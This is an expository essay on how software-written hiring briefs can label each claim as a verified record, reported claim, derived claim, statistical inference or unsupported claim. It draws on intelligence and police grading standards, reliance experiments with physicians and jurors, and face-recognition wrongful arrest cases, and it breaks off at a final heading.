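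Labelling every claim as either fact or inference is most misleading for the conviction. Because a court file exists, that claim gets the same label as the licence, although the chance that the file is Bennett's is only 1 in 4. Labelling the claim about the conflict as an inference also overstates its support, because it implies some reasoning from evidence and there was none.

On the single scale, the conviction, the prediction and the conflict are all "low", but the manager should get a date of birth to check the conviction, ask Bennett about the prediction and ignore the conflict. Separate marks distinguish the three but take more space, and they still don't show that the conviction needs to be checked against a date of birth.

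Wording can express that ("matched by name and birth year only"), and it stays with the sentence when someone copies it. But software can't easily sort or count free wording, and models often change it when they rewrite a text. Attribution can also make a solid claim sound shaky, as in "According to the state register, her licence is active." Vitali and Pasqual observe that adding a source often signals limited commitment, since a writer who saw no problem with a claim would have little reason to say who made it. A vendor can avoid some of these problems by storing the kind and strength as data and having ordinary code turn them into fixed phrases.

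### Judgments and information in intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies have had a written standard for separating information from judgment since 2007. A flawed 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons helped prompt Congress to demand one. The current version, known as ICD 203, is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must distinguish the underlying intelligence from their assumptions (suppositions that frame or support an argument) and their judgments (conclusions they draw from the intelligence and the assumptions). When an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they also name indicators that would change the judgment. The prediction about Bennett assumes that she will behave like past employees with similar histories, and a three-year lease on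 a flat near the hospital would be an indicator against it.

The standard also assigns terms to probabilities, in seven bands from 1 to 99 percent. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55 and "likely" 55 to 80. Of the applicants the hospital's model flags, 47 percent leave within a year, so the correct term under this standard is "roughly even chance" rather than "likely".

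Likelihood is separate from the analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgment. If two of seven similar pharmacists left, an analyst would estimate a 29 percent chance that the next one will leave, but with low confidence. If the same 29 percent came from 7,000 pharmacists, the analyst could be much more confident in it. The standard forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

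That rule hasn't ended the confusion. In a 2019 paper released in 2024, the National Intelligence University reported that most agencies used the same three confidence levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about the criteria for them. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". The paper calls likelihood and confidence "separate but not separable", and gives the nonsensical example of judging with low confidence that an invasion will "almost certainly" happen tomorrow. One analyst complained of trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales". The paper doesn't count how often readers misunderstood, and its examples are now several years old. Still, the analysts were trained writers with an official definition of every probability word, so it's unreasonable to expect a recruiter to work out what "moderate confidence" means without help.

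### Grading the source and how it knows

British police put two grades on a piece of intelligence. In the system that College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* sets out, a number shows whether the source is reliable (1), untested (2) or not reliable (3). A source counts as reliable only if it is competent and its past information has generally held up. A letter then shows how the source knows:

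- A: the source knows it directly, for example from seeing it;
- B: the source knows it indirectly, but separate grade A intelligence corroborates it;
- C: someone else told the source;
- D: there is no means of assessing it;
- E: there is reason to think it is false.

A third code governs sharing. A letter to the hospital from Bennett's former manager would be graded 2A if it described a quarrel the manager had witnessed, and 2C if the manager had heard about the quarrel from a colleague. A second letter based on the same colleague's story wouldn't raise the grade to B, because corroboration must come from a different original source. This handles hearsay better than anything in Bennett's original brief.

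The scheme has no letter for a calculation or a prediction, though. A camera can count as a reliable source, and a force might give the same grade to face-recognition software that is usually right. The letters would then not show that a match is a statistical inference about identity. The grades also depend on what sources tell the police about themselves. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia began "I recall seeing someone", and an officer who took that literally would grade the tip 2A. But under the guidance, staff should question the source before grading, and an officer who couldn't would have good reason to choose D.

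The text of a British police intelligence report must not reveal how close the source was to the events, because that could expose an informant, so a reader has only the grade to go on. An employer seldom has such a reason to withhold details, and Bennett can't respond to a "2C" unless she learns what it refers to. Grades also stay on file after the grading system changes. College of Policing's *Intelligence report* includes reference material for forces that still hold intelligence graded under an earlier 5×5×5 scheme, and a vendor should likewise store the label version with each brief.

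NATO uses a similar pair of marks, called the Admiralty Code, which rates the source from A to F and the information from 1 to 6. F and 6 mean that the source or information can't be judged, which distinguishes "unknown" from "bad". Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review older tests in which people were supposed to judge the two separately but mostly gave matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3. If the number can nearly always be predicted from the letter, it adds little. In another old test, US Army captains interpreted the same codes in two different tasks, and their answers did not clearly agree in a third of cases.

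Kelly and colleagues then asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people outside the profession to rate information with various codes. Both marks affected the ratings in both groups. The analysts considered an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) more trustworthy than a confirmed report from an unreliable one (E1), but judged E1 more likely to be accurate. The other participants also found A5 more trustworthy, but showed no clear difference on accuracy. Readers who see both marks can therefore make different choices depending on whether they consider trust or accuracy. A manager who asks "can I trust this?" may give too much weight to a respectable source, such as a court file, even when the claim is doubtful because the file is about someone else.

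### Verb endings that show the source

Some languages build such marks into their grammar. In Turkish, a speaker describing a past event must choose a verb ending that shows how they know about it, as *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* explains. *Çocuk pastayı yedi* means the child ate the cake and the speaker saw it. *Çocuk pastayı yemiş* also means the child ate the cake, but the speaker heard about it or worked it out, perhaps from the crumbs. The example comes from *The role of external factors on the reactivation of the heritage language*.

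The most useful feature for a label designer is that Turkish speakers have to mark their source, whereas a programmer can leave a medical verification code blank. However, the marks are coarse. The ending *-miş* covers both hearsay and inference, so a claim about Bennett's quarrel would get the same ending whether it came from a letter or a guess. The contrast also concerns past events, so it offers no model for labelling a prediction.

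People don't always keep the distinction, even when their grammar marks it. *Looking at the evidence in visual world* describes a study in which Turkish children aged three to six used the endings appropriately but had difficulty distinguishing their meanings. Heritage speakers, who grow up with Turkish at home in a country where another language dominates, tend to replace the indirect ending with the direct one. That turns "I heard she left" into something closer to "I saw her leave". Language models often err in the same direction with hedges. The Turkish findings are about language learning, so they are only an analogy for reading a screen, but they suggest that people can produce a label correctly without fully understanding it.

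### Letting a table choose the words

Cochinescu takes the choice of hedge away from the language model altogether. Ordinary code looks up the form of each answer in a fixed table, using four types of origin and three bands of confidence:

| Origin of the claim | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | Decline | Weak statement | Flat assertion |
| Retrieved document | Weak statement | Fairly confident statement | Flat assertion |
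| Inference | Decline | Weak statement | Fairly confident statement |
| Told by the user | Weak statement | Fairly confident statement | Fairly confident statement |

The program records each answer's origin based on the path it took to reach that answer, so the model doesn't have to classify its own claims. Confidence is the lower of two numbers: the average probability of the answer's tokens and the share of eight repeated answers that agree with it. The code enforces the ban on stating inferences as fact, so the ban holds for any model.

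The test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model that had learned 45 of 60 capital cities. Cochinescu ran it through 120 scripted conversations of 24 turns each, in which half of the users' statements and corrections were false. The rate of confidently stated falsehoods was 8.7 percent when the software asserted everything, about 3.0 percent with gating by confidence alone, and 1.8 percent with the full table. Origin therefore made a difference of 1.2 percentage points, which failed the check because Cochinescu had set a minimum of 2 beforehand. Most of the improvement came from confidence and from declining to answer. The full version answered 83 percent of questions, while the version that asserted everything answered 92.5 percent.

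The table's wording was also too cautious. Cochinescu had set "fairly confident" to represent about 60 percent, but 96.8 percent of the answers worded that way were correct. Nearly all the answers with this wording, 609 of 660, were counted as inferences, but the program had used a fixed rule to look up a country's continent from its capital. In the terms used for Bennett's brief, these are derived claims, like the 14-month gap, and it makes little sense to hedge them like guesses about her future. The experiment therefore didn't test the ban on asserting statistical inferences about people, and its result is a good argument for giving calculations their own row.

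The choice of confidence signal affected the AUROC more than the origin rules did. When token probability alone set the wording, the AUROC was 0.41, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. With agreement among repeated answers, it was 0.66. The model gave one out-of-date capital with an average token probability of 0.94, high enough for a flat assertion, while the cap on inferences limited how confidently it could state correct continents. The cap therefore partly explains the poor score. Without the origin rules, the AUROC for token probability was 0.57.

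We can conclude very little about large models from these results. The conversations reused the same 60 facts, so Cochinescu also calculated the uncertainty by resampling facts, and the ranges became 0.30 to 0.57 for token probability and 0.45 to 0.89 for agreement. Both ranges include chance, so the ranking is uncertain even for this small model. A vendor can still sensibly adopt the ban on stating inferences as facts, whatever model it uses.

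The wording also needs to change. Cochinescu's program introduces what a user said with "I believe", without naming the user. In a recruiting brief, "I believe she worked at Harlow Pharmacy" would present the applicant's own statement as the software's opinion.

### Two specifications for the stored record

Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, divide statements into base facts from admitted sources, facts that follow from these by declared rules, and hypotheses, which include anything a model proposes. Only new evidence or a valid derivation can promote a hypothesis, not a score, a similarity measure or a language model's assertion. They prove that replacing every learned part of the system leaves this boundary unchanged, and that the derived facts are true if the sources are correct and the rules valid. The paper is a mathematical blueprint, and its assumption that the sources are correct is a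 strong one. If the hospital admits CVs as a source, Bennett's job dates become base facts alongside her licence, so a brief needs to divide base facts more finely.

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) specifies the record that should accompany an AI answer. The record must link each claim to its evidence and mark each measurement as measured, heuristic, synthesized or unavailable. If a measurement is unavailable, the record must give a reason and may not substitute zero or a default. The confidence field for Bennett's conflict would then read "unavailable: no source found", which is much better than an invented 40 percent.

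The published tests don't yet show that the approach works. Two automatic scores meant to separate claims the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't mention reached an AUC of 0.008, against a target of at least 0.65, which means they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. In a separate experiment, a model was supposed to answer from a single selected unit of knowledge, but this failed in all 15 cases. In another experiment, the software cut the passage containing the answer before the model received the text in 118 of 221 cases. A repair later fixed this fault. A recruiting system with the fault could report that Bennett's file mentions no conflict when the page that mentions one never reached the model. Ozturk and Aydiner, who belong to the organisation that develops the software, have proposed testing whether human reviewers find the claims supported, but have not yet run the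 test.

### Bennett's brief with labels

Suppose the hospital's software received Bennett's CV on 2 March and writes the brief on 9 March. The full record behind her six sentences could look like this:

| Statement | Kind | Source and date | Strength | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state register lists her licence as active | Verified record | Pharmacy board's register, 9 March, matched by licence number | High, since the board itself grants and suspends licences | A later look-up or a notice from the board |
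| Her CV lists Harlow Pharmacy from 2019 to 2023 | Reported claim | Bennett's CV, 2 March | Nobody has checked the dates | A reply from Harlow |
| A court in another county convicted someone with her name and birth year | Record with unresolved identity | Court file, retrieved 9 March | 1 in 4 that the file is hers | The full date of birth from the court |
| The dates on her CV leave a 14-month gap | Derived claim | Subtraction on 9 March, from the CV of 2 March | Exact if the CV is right and complete | A corrected date or a job missing from the CV |
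| A model flagged her application | Statistical inference about her leaving | Vendor's model, 9 March; last year's staff as comparison group | 47% of flagged applicants leave within a year, against 20% of all applicants | Wrong input, a better comparison group or news of her plans |
| She left her last job after a conflict | Unsupported claim | None | None | A named source; until then, deletion |

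The strength column deliberately mixes words, odds and percentages. Nobody has checked the CV dates, so a number for them would have no basis, and the 47 percent figure describes the flagged group rather than Bennett herself.

Few managers would read this table for every applicant, and they shouldn't see all of it anyway. The version on the screen could be:

> The state register lists her pharmacist's licence as active (checked 9 March). Her CV lists Harlow Pharmacy from 2019 to 2023, but nobody has called Harlow to confirm this. The dates on her CV leave a 14-month gap. She has left her last job, according to her CV.

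This has 44 words, while the original brief had 67. It is shorter despite the more careful wording, because three claims have gone.

### When to leave an inference out

The brief must leave out the conflict because it has no source. The conviction can stay with whoever checks identities until the check is finished, and the brief shouldn't mention the check, since a manager could easily guess what sort of result needs one. The prediction is harder to decide on because it does contain information, and under the American standard analysts should not avoid difficult judgments merely because they might be wrong. But ODNI also limits personal data in a report to what serves a specific analytic purpose. The manager wants to learn whether Bennett would stay, and a question at the interview would reveal more than a flag that is wrong more often than right.

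In medicine, even a weak inference can belong in the brief. If a model estimates a 15 percent chance of internal bleeding in an unconscious patient, the doctor can't ask the patient and may lose an hour by not knowing the estimate. A scan would settle the matter at modest cost. The brief should include an inference if it would lead the reader to a useful check or precaution. It should omit an inference if the most likely effect is a rejection that nobody will ever test, or if it concerns a trait, such as "team player", that no outcome could disprove.

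Removing the sentence that states the prediction achieves nothing if the software still sorts applicants by the score. The vendor must either show the prediction or take it out of the ranking too.

### Conclusions from mixed claims

Suppose the hospital requires an active licence and three years in a pharmacy, and the software concludes that Bennett qualifies. One premise is a verified record and the other comes from her CV. The conclusion's label should follow four steps:

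1. List the claims that the conclusion needs, meaning those without which it would fail.
2. Give it the weakest kind of support among them.
3. Name the weakest claim in the sentence.
4. Raise the label only when new evidence arrives, never because of a higher score.

The result would be "She meets both requirements if the Harlow dates on her CV are right." The software can also state how far off the dates could be without changing the conclusion. Even if Bennett started on the last day of 2019, she would have worked at Harlow for three years and three months by the end of March 2023. Following the same steps, the software would label "not recommended" a statistical inference if it depends on the flag, no matter how many verified records appear beside it.

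For the second step, the vendor can rank the kinds of claim from highest to lowest as verified record, derived claim, reported claim, statistical inference and unsupported claim. A derived claim can't rank above the records it uses, so the 14-month gap counts as a reported claim here. The order is a convention about wording and doesn't always match accuracy, since a well-tested model may be right more often than a careless colleague. If the conclusion depends on both a reported claim and a statistical inference, the brief should name both.

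A conclusion that depends on several claims can be less certain than the weakest of them. Suppose the hospital also requires a clean criminal record, and the chances are 99 percent that the licence is active, 85 percent that the Harlow dates are right and 75 percent that the conviction belongs to someone else. If errors are independent and Bennett has no other convictions, the chance that Bennett meets all three requirements is 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75, or 63 percent, so printing the lowest figure, 75 percent, would be too optimistic. If the errors may be related, the true figure can be anywhere from 59 to 75 percent.

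Independent sources, by contrast, can improve a conclusion's label. If Harlow's payroll office confirms the dates from its own files, the conclusion no longer depends on the CV and can take the better label.

### Keeping the marks few

With 200 applicants, six labels per brief make 1,200 labels, and readers soon stop noticing a mark that appears on every line. The vendor could label only the exceptions, but then has to decide what an unmarked sentence means. If no mark means "verified", a rumour or a guess looks verified whenever its label is lost in copying. It is safer to mark verified records and treat unmarked sentences as unchecked. Losing a label then makes Bennett's licence look less certain than it is, which the manager can correct by looking it up again.

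## What readers do with labels

Marking only the verified records keeps a brief readable, but the marks are useful only if they change what the manager does. Suppose Bennett's brief does mention the conviction, with the note "matched by name and birth year only". The manager may notice that the match is doubtful and ask the court for a full date of birth. That may settle whether the conviction is hers, or a clerk may just repeat the name and the manager may take that as confirmation. The manager may then treat Bennett differently, or may reject her anyway because there are 199 other applicants.

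Studies often measure one of these four outcomes and draw conclusions about the others. If 80 percent of managers notice the note, half of those check, 90 percent of the checks succeed and 80 percent of the managers with a correct result act on it, the note changes only 29 percent of decisions. A survey of whether managers understood the note would make it look far more effective. Managers can also skip steps and still treat Bennett fairly, for example by disregarding the conviction without checking it.

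### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a single figure for how often people follow an AI can't measure it. The clearest method is to have people answer alone, show them the advice and let them change their answers. Researchers then calculate two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which people switched to the advice, out of those where they were wrong and the advice was right.
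- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which people kept their answer, out of those where they were right and the advice was wrong.

Someone who always follows the software's advice scores 100 percent on the first measure and zero on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this method with 46 physicians who answered questions about skin diseases. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent after they saw a model's answers and the passages it cited. In 171 cases, the physician was wrong at first and the model was right, and the physician switched in 110 of them (64 percent). In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65 percent). In the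 other 17, the physician gave up a right answer after seeing wrong advice, even though average accuracy rose.

Having people answer before they see the advice may make them more careful than they are at work, where a manager usually reads the brief before forming an opinion. Many experiments therefore show the advice immediately and compare how often different groups agree with it. But the agreement rate includes people who would have given the same answer without the advice.

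### Professionals and planted errors

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 physicians to diagnose six fictional patients in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI. They could consult advice from GPT-4o alongside ordinary references. Half received the model's advice unaltered, and the other half received advice with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic scores of 84.9 percent with the unaltered advice and 73.3 percent with the planted errors. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

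If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points. About 70 percent of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the errors probably lowered scores more among those who read them.

GPT-4o's age matters little here because the researchers supplied the errors. A more serious limitation is that no group worked without AI, so the trial shows only how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice. With no advice, they might have scored lower than either group. The trial does suggest that a general lesson in doubting AI, which is roughly what a disclaimer offers, doesn't enable people to catch a particular mistake.

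Long experience only partly protects people against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

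Working conditions also affect how much people rely on AI. In an experiment with trained pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that reliance increased under time pressure. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer more when advice is harder to check. Both conditions apply to a recruiter who has 200 briefs and no phone number for Harlow Pharmacy.

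Evidence from a real clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier could barely tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation. The doctors were evidently not copying its text on a large scale. But the comparison doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment, which is when labels are meant to help.

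Experiments have found very different levels of reliance on AI advice in hiring. In one described by *BiasLab* (2026), people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates when they worked alone, but when they had recommendations from a race-biased AI, they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time. European Commission researchers asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions and found that they "largely ignored AI advice", according to EU Policy Lab (2024). A later summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), adds that the professionals were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

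These results are compatible if people differ in how much they trust AI but are generally poor at telling its good advice from its bad. A warning that only lowers trust wouldn't fix that, but time to think might help more. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that human recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's own, and that more deliberation made their lists fairer still.

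### A face match with a warning attached

American police departments have labelled face-recognition results for years. Detroit's 2019 policy calls a result an investigative lead that "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION", and ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* cites similar warnings elsewhere, including in Los Angeles County and at the Department of Homeland Security. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, represents some of the people arrested and wants to ban the technology. A recruiting brief needs similar wording to make clear that software has inferred an identity and nobody has confirmed it.

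Officers often act as if there were no warning. The Washington Post examined 23 departments with detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people identified by AI without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of those arrests violated the departments' own policies, according to an extract on Slashdot. The AI Incident Database quotes a police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The Post counted departments rather than searches, so its figure doesn't show how often officers heed the warning. Arrests that a warning prevented also go unreported.

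Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his August 2024 arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a sergeant from another force reported "a 93% match on facial features" without adding that this was only a lead. The investigating officer copied the phrase into the arrest warrant application, although his department's policy called such results "strictly investigative leads". Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

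The 93 percent figure was the software's measure of how similar two images were, not the probability that they showed the same man. That probability also depends on how many faces the software searched. Florida's main police face database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one in a million images of other people would score 93 or higher against a given photograph, a search of that database would still return about 38 wrong matches.

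A better label might not have helped Dillon, because the officer allegedly checked the match. He phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He also requested data from number-plate cameras, which hadn't recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. The complaint alleges that the officer left all of this out of the warrant application. These are one side's allegations, but if they are true, the process failed at the last of the four steps, because evidence against the match didn't change the decision.

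Another check, a photo lineup, wasn't independent of the software's match. Police showed the restaurant manager six photographs, and she said she was "100% percent sure" that Dillon was the man. But the software had selected Dillon because he resembled the suspect, and the other five photographs showed people who resembled Dillon, so he was likely to look most like the suspect even if he was innocent. According to the complaint, there are 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, and more than half involved a lineup of this kind.

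A British case shows how easy a proper check can be. Gould (2026) writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested Because of Police Facial Recognition Technology* that the officers who reviewed the match saw only a broad resemblance between two Asian men. The officers who came to interview Choudhury quickly agreed that he wasn't the man in the picture, but he had already spent almost ten hours in custody.

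Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, spent six months in jail for frauds committed in a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, describe how a bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that someone had identified her "using facial recognition software". The label made no visible difference there. The investigator left it out when informing police in two other counties, telling them only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case.

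### The Loomis warnings

Courts have tried a more detailed warning. In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending from an interview and criminal history. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

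Loomis objected that the scores described groups rather than him, and that he couldn't examine the secret method behind them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016, partly because judges could disagree with the score. It held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must explain the other factors supporting a sentence. It also required five written warnings:

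1. The company keeps the method secret.
2. The scores rest on group data and can't identify particular high-risk individuals.
3. Nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
4. Studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
5. Its developers designed it for decisions after sentencing.

The second warning is very close to the label that Bennett's prediction needs. But *State v. Loomis*, the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, predicts that the warnings will have little effect. A judge can't learn from them how much to discount the score, and can't work it out without seeing the method. The comment also predicts *anchoring*, in which seeing a number pulls people's own estimates towards it even if they know the number is weak evidence.

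In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. The participants judged fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Plainer language made essentially no difference, nor did telling participants how inaccurate the machine's predictions were.

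An unchanged decision doesn't prove that a warning failed. Someone who refuses bail above a 40 percent risk should still refuse if a warning lowers their estimate from 60 to 50 percent, even though they took the warning seriously. More worryingly, participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who would reoffend. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, people followed the machine less, but mainly in cases where its advice was closer to the truth.

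In a separate experiment, 225 online workers predicted whether 40 real defendants would commit another crime within two years. Accuracy was 54.2 percent among those who saw no COMPAS score, 51.0 percent among those who saw the score, and 53.5 percent among those who saw the score with a disclaimer. None of these differences was statistically significant. The disclaimer mentioned only possible unfairness to minority offenders, so the experiment did not test the warning on group data. In a follow-up, the researchers raised or lowered the scores by up to three points on a ten-point scale. Participants who saw the raised scores gave the same defendants an average rating of 5.96, compared with 3.88 from those who saw the lowered scores.

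### Hedges

Warnings like these apply to a whole tool, so readers may not know what to do about any one claim. A hedge in the sentence itself is more specific. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions and gave most participants help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges at the start of the system's answers, such as "I'm not sure, but", made participants less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more likely to answer correctly. Accuracy seemed to improve because participants accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

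This is some of the best evidence that wording can change decisions, but it is awkward for anyone designing a brief, because the more effective hedge doesn't tell the reader what kind of support a claim has. "I'm not sure, but she left her last job after a conflict" might make the manager more cautious while still passing on something the software made up. "According to her CV" is more informative but closer to the impersonal hedges, and the experiment didn't test it.

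In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways to reduce overreliance on AI advice. They gave 400 people law-school reasoning questions and photographs of jars of beans to count, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some participants saw a disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance without a direct answer. These measures made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but mostly by making them less likely to accept any advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the reasoning questions. Guidance without an answer helped people stick to their own correct answers but took them much longer. A recruiter who learns to doubt a whole brief will also doubt the verified facts in it, such as Bennett's licence.

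### Marks on answers, steps and words

Labels on separate claims should avoid this problem by showing readers which claims to doubt. Villavicencio and colleagues tested uncertainty labels at three levels of detail with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each participant answered eight medical questions with a model's help, and half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. A fourth group saw no labels.

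| Marks | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Per answer | 65.7% | No clear change | No clear change | 61.7% |
| Per step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Per word | 73.0% | No clear change | No clear change | 64.8% |

The step-level marks reduced outside checking. The word-level marks increased agreement with the model by about six points whether its answers were right or wrong, so the red shading didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

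People who saw step-level marks searched the web about twice as often when the model was wrong as when it was right, while people who saw no marks showed no clear difference. The marks may therefore have directed fewer searches to where they were more needed. But the searches didn't produce more correct answers, perhaps because the questions were hard and the model was often overconfident. One participant described searching carefully and feeling very confident but got only half the questions right, though a count of clicks would have classed this person as an ideal user.

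### Sources and explanations

A link to the source lets readers check an answer, and it can also change their decision when they don't open it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people a model's answers with or without an explanation and with or without links. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, and they reduced reliance on wrong answers. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

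Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that participants clicked on the links only 22 to 28 percent of the time. They suggest that some of the links' apparent benefit came from the reputation of the linked sites, which the original researchers had vetted for accuracy. In their own experiment, 208 people could open the evidence inside the same window. Participants consistently named it as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used it less when they also had a written explanation. A recruiting brief should therefore let the manager open the relevant lines of Bennett's CV next to the claim.

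Chanda and colleagues found what can go wrong when a source only seems to support a claim. Their physicians judged whether each cited passage supported the model's answer before deciding whether to change their own:

| Behaviour | Saw a supporting passage | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physician switched to right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Right physician resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

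When the passages looked supportive, physicians usually accepted the advice, which helped them when it was right. When it was wrong, 15 of 23 abandoned a correct answer. The numbers are small, and the physicians weren't randomly assigned to see good or bad citations. A physician who already half believed an answer may have been quicker to judge its source supportive. Still, the pattern is consistent with the problem of genuine quotations that establish only part of a claim. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the linked pages were accurate, so a reader who opened one could often discover that an answer was wrong. A passage chosen because it resembles the wrong answer is much less likely to reveal the error.

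Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured the third outcome, successful checking, directly. Participants judged the accuracy of facts that AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30 percent of the facts were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three most relevant passages, and a third had a model's explanation. Participants with passages worked faster than those with the full article and were about as accurate overall, though the article may be better for complicated answers. Participants with explanations were also fast but missed more errors. This result is unsurprising because the researchers had instructed the model to justify the extracted answer, but commercial software that explains its own output does much the same.

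### What an unmarked sentence implies

If the brief marks some claims as doubtful, the manager may assume that someone has checked the rest. Researchers who study warnings on false news call this the *implied-truth effect*. The manager has reason to trust the unmarked claims somewhat more, but not to treat them as verified. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and the software puts a warning on 12 of the 20 false claims and on 8 of the true ones. That leaves 72 true and 8 false claims without a warning, so an unmarked claim is 90 percent likely to be true, compared with 80 percent before the warnings were added.

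The gain also depends on how much of the text the software examined. If it skipped a random half of the claims and marked the rest at the same rates, an unmarked claim would be only 84 percent likely to be true, and the manager couldn't tell whether the software had examined it.

Red shading on a few words could also lead readers to trust the unshaded ones, which would help explain why Villavicencio and colleagues found more agreement with word-level marks. But they didn't ask participants about the unshaded words, and people may have agreed more because the detailed display looked sophisticated. A direct test would be to show managers the same unmarked sentence in two briefs, one with warnings on other sentences and one with no warnings, and ask how likely the sentence is to be true. Until someone runs that test, marking only the verified records remains the safer choice.

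### How far these results apply to a hiring manager

Most of the experiments on hedges and displays tested lay people on questions with one right answer. A hiring manager has professional experience and different incentives, since rejecting a good applicant may have no consequences for the manager. The experiments also planted errors far more often than a good system should make them. In practice, an effect is therefore more likely to have the same direction than the same size.

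A radiologist can look at a mammogram and see that a suggestion is wrong, but twenty years in recruitment won't help anyone judge whether Laura Bennett quarrelled with her last employer. On such claims, a professional depends on the label almost as much as a lay reader does. Expertise should matter more for predicting whether someone will stay in a job, because an experienced pharmacy manager may know that a gap for family care is a poor predictor of that.

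None of these experiments tested a label that distinguishes records from inferences within a brief about one person. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's test came closest, because the Wisconsin warnings mention group data, but participants saw a series of warnings about a single score. Kim and colleagues' hedges and the marks in Villavicencio and colleagues' study expressed uncertainty, but a verified record and a prediction can both be uncertain. The police warnings separate an inference from an identification, but nobody randomly assigned them to officers.

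A proper trial would give recruiters briefs containing known errors, with and without labels for the kind of support, and record all four outcomes. It would have to be large, because detecting a rise in relative self-reliance from 65 to 75 percent takes about 325 relevant decisions per version at the usual standards of statistical power. In Chanda and colleagues' study, only 48 of 736 decisions were relevant, so at that rate each version would need about 5,000 decisions in total. Planting more errors would reduce that number but make the task less like ordinary work.

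### Readers who come later

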